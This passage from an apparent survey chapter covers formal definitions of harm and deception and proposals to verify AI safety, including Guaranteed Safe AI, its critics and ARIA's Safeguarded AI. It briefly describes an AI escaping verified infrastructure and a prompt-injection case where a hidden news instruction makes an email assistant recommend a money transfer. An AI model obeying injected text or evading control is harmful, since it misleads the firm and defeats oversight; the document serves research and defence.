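H2 relies on Halpern's definition of causation. For x to cause o, both must have happened, x must contain nothing irrelevant, and changing x to x′ must produce o′, with certain other variables held at their actual values if necessary. Without the option to hold variables fixed, this would be the ordinary "but for" test, under which x caused o if o would not have happened without x.

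*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) turns this into an amount. The harm is the largest value, over all the alternatives, of

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

With survival as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 16%, because 20% of patients die after it and four in five of them would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 20%, because it causes every death that follows it, including the deaths of patients the disease would have killed anyway.

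The two definitions agree that treatment 1 is less harmful but disagree about whether it harms anyone. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine usually measures harm against a placebo, and that a drug that works less well than another is less beneficial, not harmful. They also allow other defaults. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the natural default is treatment 1, and giving nothing has an expected harm of 30% in this model.

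### Hard cases from philosophy

Philosophers have collected cases that cause trouble for simple definitions of harm. In one, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both definitions can give this answer, one by making "no gift" the default action and the other by setting the default utility at Robin's welfare without the clubs. Beckers and colleagues compare this with a customer who leaves no tip. This does not harm the waiter in countries where nobody expects a tip, but it seems reasonable to say that it does in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, even though the causal equations are the same in both places.

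In another case, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he is no worse off for the heart attack, and by the "but for" test it did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues add a variable for "the cannonball kills him", which is false because he was already dead. If we hold it false and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

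Richens and colleagues handle such cases by counting only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller choose the paths that give the desired answer. Richens and colleagues defend the choice with two stories that have identical equations. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him being tortured to death. Many people think the thief harmed Bob and Alice did not, so something outside the equations has to account for the difference.

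They also give a counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' definition. An officer does not try to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had swum out, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The definition lets us hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, in which case a rescue would have worked. Under the definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, although he could not have saved him. H3 does not prevent this result, because the soldier dies either way.

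Whether a harm counts as strict can also depend on which actions the model includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and injures its passenger, Bob. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the vehicle. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option and he is right about his driving, the harm was strict.

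Some actions determine who will exist. Suppose a woman is taking a medicine that would give any child she conceives now a lasting illness, though the child's life would still be well worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a different, healthy child. Many people think she should wait, yet a child conceived now could not complain of being worse off, since that child would never have existed if she had waited. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

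Richens and colleagues' formula requires a utility for this child in the case where the woman waits. If the modeller gives non-existence a utility of 0 and the child's life 0.7, the harm is max{0, 0 − 0.7} = 0. Under the other definition, H1 can hold because the child is below a default of full health, but H2 fails because no alternative gives this child more than 0.7. A modeller could instead find harm by using a single variable for "the health of her next child", which compares two different people as if they were one. The definitions do not settle whether this is legitimate.

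### What the definitions leave to the user

Both groups accept that their definitions need outside inputs. Richens and colleagues let the person asking the question choose the default action, just as a researcher measuring a treatment's effect has to choose what to compare it with. The simplest default is doing nothing, and the British research agency ARIA has used a "do-nothing" comparison in its plans for safe AI. But under that default, a lifeguard who watches someone drown would not count as causing harm.

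Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can express a moral disagreement as a disagreement about the default utility. In one of their examples, a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would bring full health but carries a small risk of death. If the default is full health, the medicine has an expected harm of nearly 0.5 and surgery has far less expected harm. If the patient is used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and surgery becomes more harmful.

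For an action that affects many people, *Quantifying Harm* requires a list of those people, a utility function and a default for each of them, and a list of groups that should not bear a disproportionate share of the harm. The total harm rises by a fixed penalty if the average harm in one of these groups exceeds the general average by more than a set threshold. The user chooses the penalty and the threshold, and must also decide whether to list people who are not yet born, because the formula does not determine this.

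Changing the measure of value can reverse a ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) presents three hypothetical options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection without active disease.

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
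| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. On a scale that gives these 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. On a scale of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

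Counting the patients who would do worse, without putting numbers on their outcomes, can produce a circular ranking. Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better result than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better result than strong ones, but no treatment gives at least two-thirds a better result than weak antibiotics. This is a good argument against counting patients while changing the baseline with each comparison. It does not affect Richens and colleagues' decision rule if the default stays fixed, because the rule then gives each option a single score. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions and keeps the share of people who are worse off separate from the size of their expected loss.

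### Deaths that no trial can count

Even with all these inputs, a trial cannot measure the 10% harm of treatment 2. It can show that half of untreated patients survive and that 20% of treated patients die, but not how many of those who died would have lived untreated, because the same patient cannot be both treated and untreated. The harm could be anywhere from 0% to 20% of treated patients. The model gives 10% only because it assumes that allergic patients are as likely as others to be robust.

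The same range applies to treatment 1, under which 20% of patients also die. The claim that it harms nobody comes from knowing its mechanism, which either cures the patient or does nothing.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition that trials can test, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard of care. This avoids unobservable comparisons within one patient and always gives a consistent ranking once the utilities are fixed. But it rates the two treatments as equal, so it does not capture the distinction that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture.

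### Deception, manipulation and consent

Some wrongs depend on what people think as well as on what happens to them. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published a formal definition of deception in 2023, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, which also uses causal models. In outline, S deceives T about a statement φ if

1. S intentionally causes T to believe φ,
2. φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

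Suppose a seller leads a buyer to believe that a damaged car has never been in a crash. If the seller believes it too, the third condition is not met and the seller has made an honest mistake. If the buyer got the idea from overhearing a joke, the seller did not intend the belief. The definition does cover a seller who misleads the buyer with true statements, or who says nothing and paints over the damage.

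Investigators can check from the car's history whether φ is false, but they have to infer what the seller and buyer believed and what the seller intended. Ward and colleagues define belief and intention through behaviour, so that the definitions can apply to AI systems. Roughly, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for choosing one course of action over another. Both tests require knowing what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

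In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much an observer can learn about an AI system from its behaviour. They assume that the system chooses whatever its internal world model rates best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. In one example, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments, and its developers want to use it for patients who also take a blood-pressure drug. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done, but they favour opposite treatments for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone cannot show whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair, under one counterfactual definition of fairness. Behaviour can reveal the AI's beliefs about harm only to within a range. These limits apply to an observer who sees only behaviour, so evidence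 from inside the system might narrow the range.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of intention that could help investigators decide who is responsible after an autonomous system has caused harm.

Manipulation is harder to define. Micah Carroll and colleagues surveyed its possible meanings in 2023 and found that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A definition of manipulation that includes harm requires all the same choices about baselines and defaults as a definition of harm.

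Consent is partly a matter of record. A hospital could verify that its scheduling software obeys

□(operation on p → p has signed the form)

Valid consent also requires that the patient understood the risks and chose freely. A signature is evidence of this, but a frightened patient may sign without reading.

### Disagreement, measurement and prediction

More data would not settle the cases of the waiter and the unconceived child, because people disagree about what harm means. A legislature or regulator could choose a definition for a particular purpose, as a statute can define "vehicle". Those who disagree would then have to argue for changing the rule.

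People may accept a definition of deception and still be unable to measure its terms. The same is true of the number of patients killed by a treatment who would have lived without it. A specification can then use a range instead of an exact number. It can also substitute something measurable, such as the signature on a consent form, but a proof about the signature does not establish that the patient understood what they signed.

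In other cases the harm is clearly defined and anyone can measure it afterwards, but nobody can predict it. One example is the number of deaths an unfamiliar virus will cause. Until biologists have a better model, engineers can use a narrower property instead, such as the rule that a DNA synthesis machine makes only approved sequences.

A rule that a chatbot must never manipulate its users would face all of these obstacles. People disagree about whether hidden influence counts as manipulation if it helps the user, and investigators would have to infer what the chatbot intended. No one has a model that predicts how months of conversation will change a particular person's beliefs.

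## Plans to prove AI systems safe in the physical world

Some AI researchers want to use formal verification to control AI systems far more capable than a pacemaker or an autopilot, including systems that might try to get around their safeguards. Before taking an action in the world, such an AI would have to supply a proof, which a computer could check, that the action is safe. Defining "safe" would require formal descriptions of whatever the AI might affect, which could include machines, living things and people's decisions.

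### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and one existing proof checker is only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an AI they do not trust write programs that come with proofs, and run each program only if a small, trusted checker accepts its proof. The computer scientist George Necula proposed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s.

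Tegmark and Omohundro extend the demand for proof to physical devices. Secure hardware inside a drone, a graphics processor or a DNA synthesis machine would check for compliance with a formal specification before the device did anything. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. Requiring proof could stop the group at several points, since the design software, the data centre, the synthesis machine and the drones would each need a proof to operate.

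They divide the job into four steps:

1. Discover the knowledge and algorithms needed for a task.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

In 2023 they thought machine learning was already better than people at step 1 for many tasks. They wanted people to stay in charge of step 2, with help from AI, and considered steps 3 and 4 the hardest. They also recommended starting with properties much simpler than "don't drive humanity extinct", for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

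Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that a statement can be proved from a set of assumptions if it is true in every situation that fits them. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful enough AI may find a way to do so.

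This argument is reasonable for a computer with an exact and complete description. For a physical machine, a missing proof may only mean that the assumptions leave something out. In Jackson's lift example, proving that the car stops near the floor requires the fact that it travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car would still stop there if the assumptions omitted that fact. An attacker can also violate a proved property if one of the proof's assumptions is false. Rowhammer attacks, for example, break the assumption that memory keeps what programs store in it.

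### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Joseph Halpern, who worked on one of the formal definitions of harm. The framework has three parts:

- The world model predicts how each possible output from the AI would affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
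- The verifier checks the AI's output against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

The scheme W, S ⊢ R uses a world model W, a description S of what the AI will do, and a safety specification R. An output reaches the world only if the verifier approves it, so the AI can remain a black box.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives the two ends of each scale and a level in between.

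| Part | Lowest level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

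The proofs about ACAS X and pacemakers used hand-written rules for limited properties. The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* range much more widely. In one, an AI translates programs from C to Rust, and the world model needs to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. In another, an AI designs interventions that stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. This would require a model of how the climate responds to each intervention.

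### From a proof to a probability

A proof relative to a world model gives a probability about the real world only if someone also estimates how likely the model is to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version of the calculation. Suppose a plan has n steps, and the verifier has proved that it is safe as long as the world behaves as the model describes. Let ε be the largest probability that the model fails at any one step, given that it has been right so far. The model is then right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on, which gives

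P(safe) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 1,000, a plan with 10 steps is safe with a probability of at least 99%. For 1,000 steps, the bound falls to 37%. A controller that makes one decision a second takes 86,400 steps a day, so a 99% guarantee for a single day requires ε to be below about one in 8.6 million. A low bound means that the proof provides little assurance, but the system may still be safe, because many errors in a model do no harm.

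Often the verifier can prove only that harm is unlikely. Suppose it proves that the probability of harm is at most δ if the model is right, and let q be the probability that the model is wrong. Even if a wrong model always led to harm,

P(harm) ≤ δ + q

With δ at one in a million and q at 1%, the bound is about 1%. A better proof that reduced δ to one in a billion would hardly change it.

The verifier can establish δ, but ε and q have to come from measurement or expert judgement, and both may change. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. For example, drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The risk also grows if the AI tries thousands of plans until the verifier accepts one, because that plan is more likely than one picked at random to have dangers the model misses.

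### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of both proposals went well beyond DNA synthesis. One of his objections is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check covered bugs in the program, but not defective transistors or the physical process of landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

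He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot's answers will not spread misinformation. A user might post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer does not know whose beliefs to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

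Even a perfect theory predicts nothing without data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this in a footnote, noting that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations and to allow for the remaining uncertainty. Dickson replies that collecting the data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system.

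It is also hard to tell whether a proof applies to a particular machine. A buyer can check a proof about the design of a DNA synthesis machine, but cannot easily check that the machine on the bench matches the design. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to tell which system is answering. This makes it harder for countries with little trust in each other to rely on each other's proofs, which is one of the benefits Dalrymple and colleagues hope for. Dickson concludes that the proofs would need to come with intensive and continuous physical inspections.

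Dickson did not expect AI to remove these obstacles in time, because experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying science and an AGI would at first be no better than an expert. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, but most of his objections concern models and data, and researchers would still need measurements of human cells.

### Moving the problem to the world model

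Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Treating the model's arithmetic as exact would simplify the proof but make the result irrelevant, because computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 instead of 1.

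Dalrymple and colleagues' framework largely avoids this problem, because the verifier can check the AI's proposals instead of its parameters. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid it by having AI extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software that people can verify. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

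His other objection, which applies to both proposals, is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He says the framework has therefore "just moved [the safety problem] around a bit". He would rather have researchers work directly on threat modelling, by listing their worries and asking why each would or would not happen.

He is right that a proof cannot establish its own world model, but it can still help by shifting the question to whether the model's assumptions are right. The rules for self-driving cars, for example, assume that a car in front will brake no harder than 8 m/s², and anyone who disagrees can challenge that figure and calculate the effect of changing it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that a world model may be much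 simpler than the AI it is used to check, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong player's strategy.

Everyone already knows the rules of chess, but nobody can write down the rules for an unfamiliar virus, and a formal guarantee would add little to what experts could say by direct threat modelling.

### Replies to the critics

Omohundro's main reply is that people don't have to verify arbitrary software because they can design software whose safety is provable, and they could do the same with locks, sensors and chips. This works best for the machine itself. It is harder to extend to what the machine affects, including human bodies and societies, which nobody designed to be provable. The difficulty arises even in one critic's example that involves only software. A programmer can prove that a program does what its owner wants, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in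 somebody else's database server would require a description of that server and of every other system the program might reach.

Another reply is to choose narrow properties to prove. Besides machines that will not make listed DNA sequences, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These specifications are fairly short, but they leave other ways to cause harm. One critic pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to operate under one proven infrastructure, and he thinks the risk is highest before that infrastructure exists.

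When nobody can predict what a person will do, the world model can allow a set of behaviours and the verifier can check them all. The pacemaker proof treated heartbeats this way, and the later work on ACAS X did the same with the other pilot's manoeuvres. The set has to include what people really do, but if it is too wide, safety can't be proved. For example, no moving car is provably safe if the model allows a pedestrian to run in any direction at any speed.

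Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might be allowed to do. The attacker's knowledge might also be spread across a neural network's parameters, where no human expert could audit it.

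Finally, engineers can monitor the assumptions while the system is running. If observations do not fit the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Engineers can also approve the AI for only a short period and then require a new verification. In the earlier calculation, with ε at one in 1,000, a limit of 10 steps raises the bound from 37% to 99%. But a hundred such periods still add up to 1,000 steps, so the total risk falls only if the checks in between catch errors in the model before they do harm.

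### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that ARIA published in early 2024 said the programme would show that advanced AI can be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA has since substantially changed two of the programme's three strands and expanded the third.

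| Strand | Original plan | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | Develop an open toolkit | Expand the toolkit, with the £18 million from machine learning |
| Machine learning | Spend £18 million on adapting AI models | Cancelled |
| Applications | Two phases of projects on physical systems | Complete the first phase, drop the second, and spend £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects |

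ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the changes to the pace of AI progress. General-purpose models improved so quickly that ARIA saw more value in building a better toolkit for them than in developing its own specialised AI systems. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. That plan depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

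ARIA's change of plan means it will not run the second phase, which might have shown how well the approach works on physical systems. The change is not evidence that physical systems cannot be specified, because ARIA does not say that anyone tried to specify one and failed.

One first-phase project, SAILS, concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools. The interviews suggest how much a team may have to learn before it can write a specification. This groundwork is useful, but the models do not yet prove that an AI manages a supply chain safely.

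The revised thesis of May 2026 keeps physical systems as a longer-term goal. The toolkit is meant to let people combine differential equations, Petri nets, hybrid systems and other models in one formal language. For controllers that contain neural networks, Ammann wants AI to search for certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. One such certificate is a formula for an energy-like quantity that falls whenever the system moves, which shows that the system will settle down.

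Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application because the need is urgent and the potential for progress is unusually strong. The eight projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Medical devices, transport and energy may follow as the tools improve. ARIA has not yet decided whether to invite more applications projects in 2027. Ammann's list of unsolved problems includes Dickson's question of how an outsider can tell that a proof belongs to the system in front of them.

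### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Experts used to need years to produce verified software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use (Anthropic, 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

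OSS-Fuzz already had small test programs that pass an input to part of a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, explains that the project automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, which Claude then proved in Rocq. For a test program P, the property is roughly

∀x. size(x) < 64 MB → P exits normally on x

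"Exits normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 test programs. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below 64 MB, so no amount of testing could cover them all.

Trying to prove the property also revealed where it was false. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. One bug in the libexpat library let certain inputs overflow a region of memory.

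The guarantee covers only the parts of a library that the test programs use. It applies to code compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a formal model of the processor and the Linux operating system, so it does not automatically carry over to the different machine code on an Arm phone. It also does not require the library's answers to be right, so a library that silently dropped every second line of a document could satisfy it if no assertion caught the loss.

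In a separate proof, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a format for compressed data, conforms to the published standard. This result is stronger because it covers what the code computes as well as whether it crashes.

In both cases the property was comparatively easy to state. Programmers broadly agree that a library should not crash, and OSS-Fuzz already had the tests. For zlib, a written standard had existed for decades. Of Tegmark and Omohundro's four steps, the proof has become much easier to produce, and the specification is now more likely to delay the work.

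### Finding out what people want

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Suppose someone asks an AI to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that appeared twice. An AI could prove a program correct for either reading, but only the user knows which one they meant, so Lahiri considers checking specifications the central difficulty.

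Experts can miss errors even in short specifications. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the elements two lists a and b have in common. With r for the result, it required r to contain no duplicates and

∀x. x ∈ r → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The arrow should be ⇔, so that every shared element must appear in r. The first formula for the largest number in a list has a similar fault.

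Software can detect such faults using worked examples. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. A good specification should accept this result and reject altered versions of it, but the faulty one accepts the empty list. In the same evaluation, these automatic checks found three specifications that people had rated wrongly and two that were inconsistent. The method needs correct examples and alterations that resemble real mistakes.

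The tool TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they differ, and prompts the user to say whether a particular result is right. For instance, the user might be asked whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. Answering no rules out every program that keeps duplicates. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on short benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Vernie and Grabmair compare legal translations in a similar way, by looking for cases where two versions disagree.

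Sometimes nobody thinks to write a rule down. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) imagine an AI assistant that drafts client emails at a financial firm. An attacker hides an instruction in a news article, telling any AI that summarises it to recommend a money transfer. The assistant obeys, and a busy manager sends the email. Kumar and Jha suggest a rule that news may inform a summary but not produce recommendations. Software can track where text came from, but deciding what counts as a recommendation requires judgement. A narrower rule, such as allowing drafts to contain only account numbers already in the firm's records, is easier to check and would have blocked this attack.

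Questions like TiCoder's are harder to use for a machine in the physical world. A programmer can say what a list program should do, but a self-driving car also affects pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who may want different things. Ammann treats collecting and combining such preferences as a separate research problem. The people affected can decide how much risk they will accept at a crossing, but somebody has to measure how quickly the car stops on a wet road.
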